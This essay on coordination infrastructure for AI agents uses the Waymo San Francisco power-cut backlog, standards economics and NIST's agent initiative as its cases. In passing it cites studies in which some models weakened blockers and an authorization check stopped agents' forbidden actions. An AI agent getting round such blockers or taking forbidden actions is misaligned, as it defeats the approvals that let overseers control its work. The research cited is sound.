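People who answer agents' questions are a shared resource too. Suppose ten operators supervise a fleet of driverless vehicles and each takes 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, 10 requests arrive each minute, which leaves the operators time to spare. If a power cut knocks out the traffic lights and requests rise to 60 a minute, the operators can keep up with only a third of them.

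The queue now grows by 40 requests a minute. After ten minutes, 400 are waiting. If the operators take them in order, the last one waits 400 ÷ 20 = 20 minutes. Even if arrivals drop back to 10 a minute once 400 are waiting, the operators need another 40 minutes to clear the queue, because new requests take up half their capacity.

Keeping up with 60 requests a minute would take 30 operators. Ten operators would have only 10 seconds for each request, and they would probably start approving without looking properly. It may be better to reduce the number of requests. If an operator confirms that the lights at a junction are out, that answer could apply to every vehicle approaching the junction for the next few minutes.

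A long wait also makes the request out of date. If a vehicle asks at 6:00 whether it may cross a junction, it can't safely act at 6:20 on an answer based on conditions at 6:00. The request should expire, or the vehicle should update the operator's picture. An update should keep the request's place in the queue, because otherwise every vehicle with a long wait would add a second request and lengthen the wait for all of them.

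### The San Francisco power cut

Something similar happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Robotaxis run by Waymo stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, reports that the company had more than 800 vehicles in the Bay Area.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. On the day of a large power outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog. This delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. The company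 responded to the backlog by giving vehicles information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. It didn't publish the number of requests or how long vehicles waited.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, which covers a later hearing, reports that about 70 people at a time were available to assist Waymo's entire global fleet, and that the system was overwhelmed. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) gives the fleet size as more than 2,500 vehicles, or at least 35 per person. There were 63 reports of cars stopped in intersections.

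CBS News also reports that mobile service failed and cars lost contact with the company. Unlike a backlog, this problem can't be solved by adding staff, because the cars can't reach them. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog, so it isn't clear how many cars stopped for each reason.

The city and the company also had trouble handing problems to each other. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., apparently without telling him at once. The chief executive answered his first reports with a thumbs-up, which confirmed receipt but did not indicate who was moving the car or when the road would be open. At 8:24 p.m. she wrote that all the locations were clear, and that her teams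 had cleared them before 7 p.m. and had said they would inform him.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission, which issue robotaxi permits, both said they were looking into the incident. It is unclear whether either has published findings. Large events are still a problem. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards in July 2026, after Waymo vehicles were involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July.

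### From one vehicle to a fleet

An approval rule that is safe for one vehicle may be unsafe for a fleet, even if every vehicle follows it correctly. For example, if one vehicle stops to ask an operator when in doubt, at worst it holds up a few cars for half a minute. But this rule depends on a working connection, a free operator, and enough room for other traffic to get past. On an ordinary day these conditions rarely fail together, and doubts in different parts of the city are mostly unrelated. A power cut can give hundreds of vehicles the same doubt at once, and also break the connection and block the roads.

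Waymo wrote its rule in advance, when it had far fewer vehicles, and kept it as the fleet grew, so improvisation doesn't explain the failure. Fleet size changes how a protocol behaves, and a test with one vehicle can't reveal that.

Experts disagree about what should change. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, wants proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Both call for additional permit requirements once a fleet grows beyond a certain size (Reuters, 2025). Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service. He blames regulators for requiring a connection and thinks less human intervention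 would be safer.

Riggs is right that a vehicle needs a fallback that works without a connection, and extra staff alone wouldn't provide one. But if vehicles act without human confirmation and the software misjudges a certain kind of junction, every vehicle will make the same mistake there, and no operator will be able to notice the first one. The fallback also has to work when many vehicles use it together. One car may be safe stopping where it is, but ten cars doing so may block a fire engine, and pulling over works only if there is space at the kerb.

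Developers can test for this by giving the whole fleet the same problem at once and measuring how long the last vehicle waits. Software agents need the same test. If a supplier changes its address format, a hundred agents may ask the shop's database administrator within a few minutes for permission to adapt their records. If each agent names the change that prompted its request, the administrator can group the requests, examine the change once and answer them all.

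## Why interfaces and protocols go unbuilt

An agent that asks the shop's administrator for permission could easily name the change that prompted its request. Adding a field for this takes almost no work, yet developers may think of it only after a queue has formed. The claim about improvisation and late commitment offers an explanation in three parts:

- Improvised handoffs work often enough to hide the missing interface.
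- Late commitment leaves no time to build one.
- The cost of doing without an interface falls on someone other than the party who could build it.

All three concern what developers choose to build, whereas most experiments with agents measure only how well the agents perform.

### Testing the explanation

To show that improvisation hides a missing interface, a study would have to find that improvised handoffs give acceptable results but cause problems nobody records, and that developers build more interfaces once they see these problems. There is good evidence that such hidden problems occur. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, Qwen solved nearly as many tasks without the full trace but needed far more work to do so, which a developer who tracked only solved tasks would miss. Sun and colleagues' authorization check also prevented nearly all forbidden actions but left the handoff notes damaged.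 Neither experiment tested whether developers act on such information.

To test the claim about late commitment, a study would have to compare teams that had the same total time but settled their terms at different points, and count the interfaces each team built. Khatua and colleagues found fewer merge conflicts when agents planned early, but that finding concerns the outcome of a single job. This part of the claim is also doubtful. If the server agent settles the address format an hour before the release, nobody can build an interface in time, but the shop's developers can still write the format down the next day. Late commitment stops them only if the next job starts immediately or needs a completely different format.

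Even within one company, a missing interface can create work mostly for teams other than the one that would build it. Suppose a fixed handoff form takes one team 20 hours to build and saves five hours a year for each of six teams, including the builders. The company saves 30 hours in the first year, but the builders get back only five of their 20. Confirming that this keeps interfaces from being built would take a study showing that developers build more of them when they must pay for the repairs that other teams make. Sumner's ban on dangerous commands is consistent with this explanation, since he dealt with the collisions himself and wrote the rule in response, but one case can't show that having to deal with them was his reason.

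A developer who knows which interface or protocol is missing and has months to build it may still leave it unbuilt if someone else bears the consequences. Lack of knowledge, lack of time and lack of incentive are therefore separate obstacles. They can reinforce each other, and removing one may achieve nothing while another remains.

None of these experiments tests the whole explanation, because the researchers chose the arrangements and watched the agents. A direct test would need a company with many teams. Researchers could show a random half of the teams how long their successors spend on repairs, require a random half to settle formats a week before release, and charge a random half for the repairs. Drawing each half separately would produce every combination. After a year, they could count the interfaces each team had built and still used.

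### Coordination neglect

Organisations had trouble fitting work together long before they used AI agents. *Coordination neglect* (Heath and Staudenmayer, 2000) attributes this to people's lay theories, or everyday beliefs, about how to organise. People tend to focus on dividing a task and overlook the need to integrate the parts afterwards.

One likely reason is that dividing up work immediately produces something definite, such as a list of assignments with a name beside each, while nobody may be responsible for integration until the parts fail to fit. Advice about agents shows the same imbalance. Anthropic recommends including four things in a subagent's brief, and only the output format directly concerns how the subagent's work will fit with the rest.

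Language-model agents can show a similar pattern. The two *CooperBench* agents, for example, agreed on which lines each would edit but hardly discussed what the code should do. Their instructions asked for exact line ranges, which may have caused this. Heath and Staudenmayer's argument concerns people, so it can't show whether models have the same tendency.

Coordination neglect can leave an interface unbuilt even if nobody improvises or commits late. Sumner prepared his main run carefully but had no rule for the shared working copy. The remedy depends on the cause. If developers overlook integration, a manager could require them to name who will combine the parts, and how, before assigning any work. This requirement would do little for a team that has noticed the problem but has no reason to solve it.

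### When each firm waits for the other

Companies that know about a suitable standard may still not adopt it. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) examines whether an industry can get stuck with an inferior standard when a better one is available.

For example, the shop and the courier each have their own message format and could switch to a shared standard. The invented numbers below give each company's yearly benefit, with the shop's first.

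| | Courier switches | Courier keeps its format |
|---|---|---|
| Shop switches | 5, 5 | −1, 2 |
| Shop keeps its format | 2, −1 | 2, 2 |

The shop and the courier both do best if both switch, but neither gains by switching alone, because it would pay for the change and get nothing from it. If they must decide at the same time and the shop thinks the courier will switch with probability *p*, switching is worth 5*p* − (1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 1, to the shop. Keeping its format is worth 2, so the shop does better by switching only if *p* is above one half.

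Farrell and Saloner found that firms with the same preferences and complete information don't get stuck. In the example, the shop can safely go first because it knows the courier will then follow to get 5 rather than 2.

Firms with incomplete information can fail to switch, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia". Suppose the shop thinks there is only a 40% chance that the courier would gain from following, since the courier's software might be expensive to change. The shop's expected payoff from going first is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, so it waits. If the courier has the same doubt about the shop, it waits too, even though both would gain from switching.

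Farrell and Saloner also discuss how far communication can solve the problem. Communication should work well here, because the courier gains nothing by tricking the shop into switching alone. But if each company preferred a different standard, each would have a reason to exaggerate how strongly it preferred its own.

The order in which firms switch standards also affects how much each one pays. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) considers an industry that can move only gradually away from a standard that already has many users. In that setting, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs of incompatibility. The first courier to switch might have to support two formats for years, while one that waits could move straight from the old format to the new. The cost is again misplaced, because the firms that make the new standard useful to others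 pay the most for it.

But an industry can also switch to a new standard too readily, so slow adoption is not always a mistake. If most firms move, users of the old standard are stranded, and Farrell and Saloner warn that this can create "excess momentum" towards the new one.

Both papers explain delay without relying on improvisation or late commitment, so they offer a serious alternative to the claim when the agents belong to different companies. They are better at explaining why firms don't adopt a standard than why nobody designs one.

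### How companies build the agents they use

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked developers how they build agents for real users. They interviewed 20 teams and received 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were in regular use or a pilot. Every survey question was optional, so some results rest on far fewer answers.

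| Practice | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote their own code instead of using an outside framework | 85% | 17 of 20 interviewed teams |
| Used a framework | 61% | Survey |
| Set the sequence of tasks in advance | 80% | 16 of 20 interviewed teams |
| Let the agent take at most 10 steps before a person intervened | 68% | 60 surveyed systems |
| Had people check the results | 74% | 31 surveyed systems |
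| Served mainly people, not other software | 92.5% | 67 surveyed systems |
| Used more than one AI model | 59% | 22 surveyed systems |

The last row counts models rather than agents, so the 59% doesn't measure how many systems pass work between agents. One voice system, for example, paired a language model with text-to-speech software. Other teams kept an old model alongside a new one because the new model would have broken part of their system.

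The interviews and the survey produced very different findings about frameworks. Interviewed teams wrote their own code mainly because they needed to connect agents to their company's private systems, because they found the basic agent loop easy to program, or because security rules prohibited outside software. Two had started with a framework and then replaced it. The survey reached a wider group, which may explain some of the difference.

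These results suggest that deployed agents don't improvise. In one insurance system, the agent always looked up a patient's coverage, then reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, then identified risks. Its developers had set the order in advance, and probably also the format of the information passed between stages. But code written for one company's systems seldom helps another. Developers do build private interfaces, so the ones that go unbuilt seem to be mainly shared ones.

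People may also be doing the work of a missing interface. Someone who steps in every few actions can notice that an approval is missing, ask about it and correct the next instruction. This could hide the need for a better interface, as claimed, or it could be a good enough substitute for one. Developers may also have had little need for a standard for messages between agents, since so few of these systems served other software.

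The sample favours certain kinds of developers. Pan and colleagues started with teams at large technology companies in their professional network, and company policies affected who could take part. They distributed the survey through Berkeley events, an industry meetup and social media. Most interviewed teams were in the Americas, with a few in Europe. The sample also leaves out failed projects, so if improvised coordination keeps agents from reaching customers, a study of deployed agents would find few examples of it.

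Pan and colleagues offer their results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Their study ended before A2A reached its first stable version, so demand for shared interfaces may have grown since.

### Standards that come too early

Developers may have a good reason to delay writing a standard, because one written too early can lock in the wrong design. FIPA based its message types on agents' beliefs and intentions, which nobody could observe. More recently, the MCP project removed sessions from its protocol, and A2A renamed every task state. Such changes are easier while a standard has few users. Once thousands of companies depend on it, even a clear improvement imposes the switching costs that Farrell and Saloner describe.

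Improvisation can help developers find out what to build, as it did for file transfers in MCP. If the project's maintainers had chosen a method first, they would have known less about what developers needed.

We would expect few shared interfaces in a new field whether the claim or this objection is right. If developers are waiting to learn, an interface should appear once many of them have repeated the same workaround, but if improvisation is the obstacle, the workarounds should continue long after the need is clear. File transfer in MCP fits the first pattern, but developers had asked for it. A successor that struggles with poor handoff notes may have no way to ask its predecessor's developers for anything.

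The objection is also weaker for needs that organisations already understand. They know, for example, that an approval needs a responsible authority. Developers could standardise that requirement now and leave uncertain parts, such as how an agent should describe its plans, to optional extensions.

### Better models

A coordination check may become unnecessary before it has saved as much time as it took to build. Suppose a check takes 20 hours to build and saves five hours a month. If a new model makes it unnecessary after three months, the developers have lost five hours. Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues reported that their prompts and surrounding code depended on a particular model's behaviour and could fail after an upgrade, which suggests that this is a real concern.

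Some coordination problems shrink as models improve. GPT-5.4 weakened far fewer blockers than most of the other models Sun and colleagues tested, and in *TeamBench* the stronger model gained less from working in a team. A developer who expects such improvements may sensibly avoid building an elaborate system to correct a model's reasoning.

But better reasoning can't give an agent information or authority it lacks. Pairs of GPT-5.5 agents did much better on *CooperBench* when each could see its partner's code. Without that access, a future model might guess the code more accurately, but it couldn't be certain. Better reasoning also can't replace credentials, version checks or the administrator's approval, so this infrastructure should remain useful for longer than instructions that compensate for a particular model's mistakes.

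### Too many protocols

Another problem may be that companies have built too many protocols. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists many. One is the Agentic Resource Discovery specification, which helps agents find tools and services and appeared in summer 2026. People from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face wrote it, with contributions from at least eight other companies. Others include AGNTCY, for discovering and identifying agents; the Agent Network Protocol; and a proposal to carry agents' messages by a new method instead of HTTP, the system that web pages use.

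Developers can also confuse protocols that share an abbreviation. "ACP" may refer to IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, or the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to programming tools.

Forrester analyst David Mooter told Branscombe that organisations are engaged in a "land grab". Branscombe points out that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services they find. Companies may therefore have a strong incentive to create a protocol even where one already exists, whereas the claim about unbuilt infrastructure would suggest the opposite.

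Competing protocols can also make companies wait. Suppose the shop is 80% sure that the courier will adopt some standard, but thinks two candidates are equally likely. Whichever one the shop picks, the chance of a match is 40%. With the payoffs in the earlier table, switching is worth 1.4 and keeping the old format is worth 2, so the shop waits. If there were only one candidate, switching would be worth 3.8.

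The number of protocols makes the problem look worse than it is, however, because many of them do different jobs, as MCP and A2A do. A field can also have several competing ways to find an agent, none of which has a place to record who can lift a blocker.

### Developers, consortia and public bodies

Farrell and Simcoe (2011) describe four ways to make products compatible. Firms can adopt a standard independently, negotiate one in a standards organisation, follow a leader, or use converters and support several standards at once. The methods differ in how likely they are to succeed, how long they take, and how they affect later competition and innovation.

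Individual developers can act fastest. They are also the natural choice to build interfaces inside one company, since outsiders don't know which facts that company's release agent needs. Between companies, a large developer can publish a standard and hope others adopt it, as Anthropic did with MCP and Google did with A2A. This avoids long negotiations, but the developer may design the standard around its own products.

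A smaller company can use a converter instead of waiting for agreement. The courier's agent could accept both versions of A2A and translate them into one internal format. But if the receiving format has no field for a piece of information, such as who must approve an action, the converter has to put it in free text or drop it.

Rivals may accept a standard more easily from a consortium such as the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both MCP and A2A. AGNTCY similarly moved from Cisco to the Linux Foundation. But agreement takes time, and companies that can afford to send engineers may have more influence than those harmed by bad handoffs. A consortium also can't make its members use the standards it publishes.

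The right builder depends partly on what a piece of infrastructure has to do. Chan and colleagues distinguish three functions:

- attributing actions and other information to particular agents, their users or other parties
- shaping how agents interact
- detecting and remedying harmful actions

The case for public involvement seems clearest for attribution. If the courier's agent books the wrong van, the shop needs to know which person or company is answerable, and that depends on law as well as software. Chan and colleagues argue that tying an agent's actions to a legal entity can build trust and discourage misuse. A consortium is better suited to setting message formats, because its engineers can revise them as agents change. For remedies, developers can build ways to undo actions in their own systems, but they need an agreement to undo an action that has already affected another company.

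In the United States, the public work falls mainly to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST set out its plan in February 2026 in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would support industry-led standards, help communities develop open-source protocols, and fund or conduct research on agents' security and identity. NIST warned that without confidence in agents and compatibility between them, developers could face a "fragmented ecosystem".

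NIST has done its most specific work on identity. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked companies about support for new protocols such as MCP, how to identify agents within a company, and which existing standards might need changes. After reading the public comments, NIST urged developers to build on established identity standards instead of returning to outdated security practices. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series of blog posts on the subject in October.

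NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* describes only a "potential" project and invites comments on its scope and feasibility. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary of the concept paper, explains that the project would not initially cover outside agents from untrusted sources. At first, the project could therefore help the shop control its own agents but not decide whether to trust an unfamiliar courier's agent.

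NIST's AI consortium has six task groups, on subjects such as testing, documentation and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. None is specifically for agent protocols. The centre that leads the agent initiative may also be losing staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the government plans to move three of the centre's senior officials. Reuters calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for the same body.

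NIST can still help without writing a standard itself. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists technical meetings and gap analyses among its activities. In Farrell and Saloner's model, companies wait because they don't know which others would switch, and they could find that out at technical meetings. A gap analysis could identify features that the competing protocols all lack, such as a field for who can lift a blocker.
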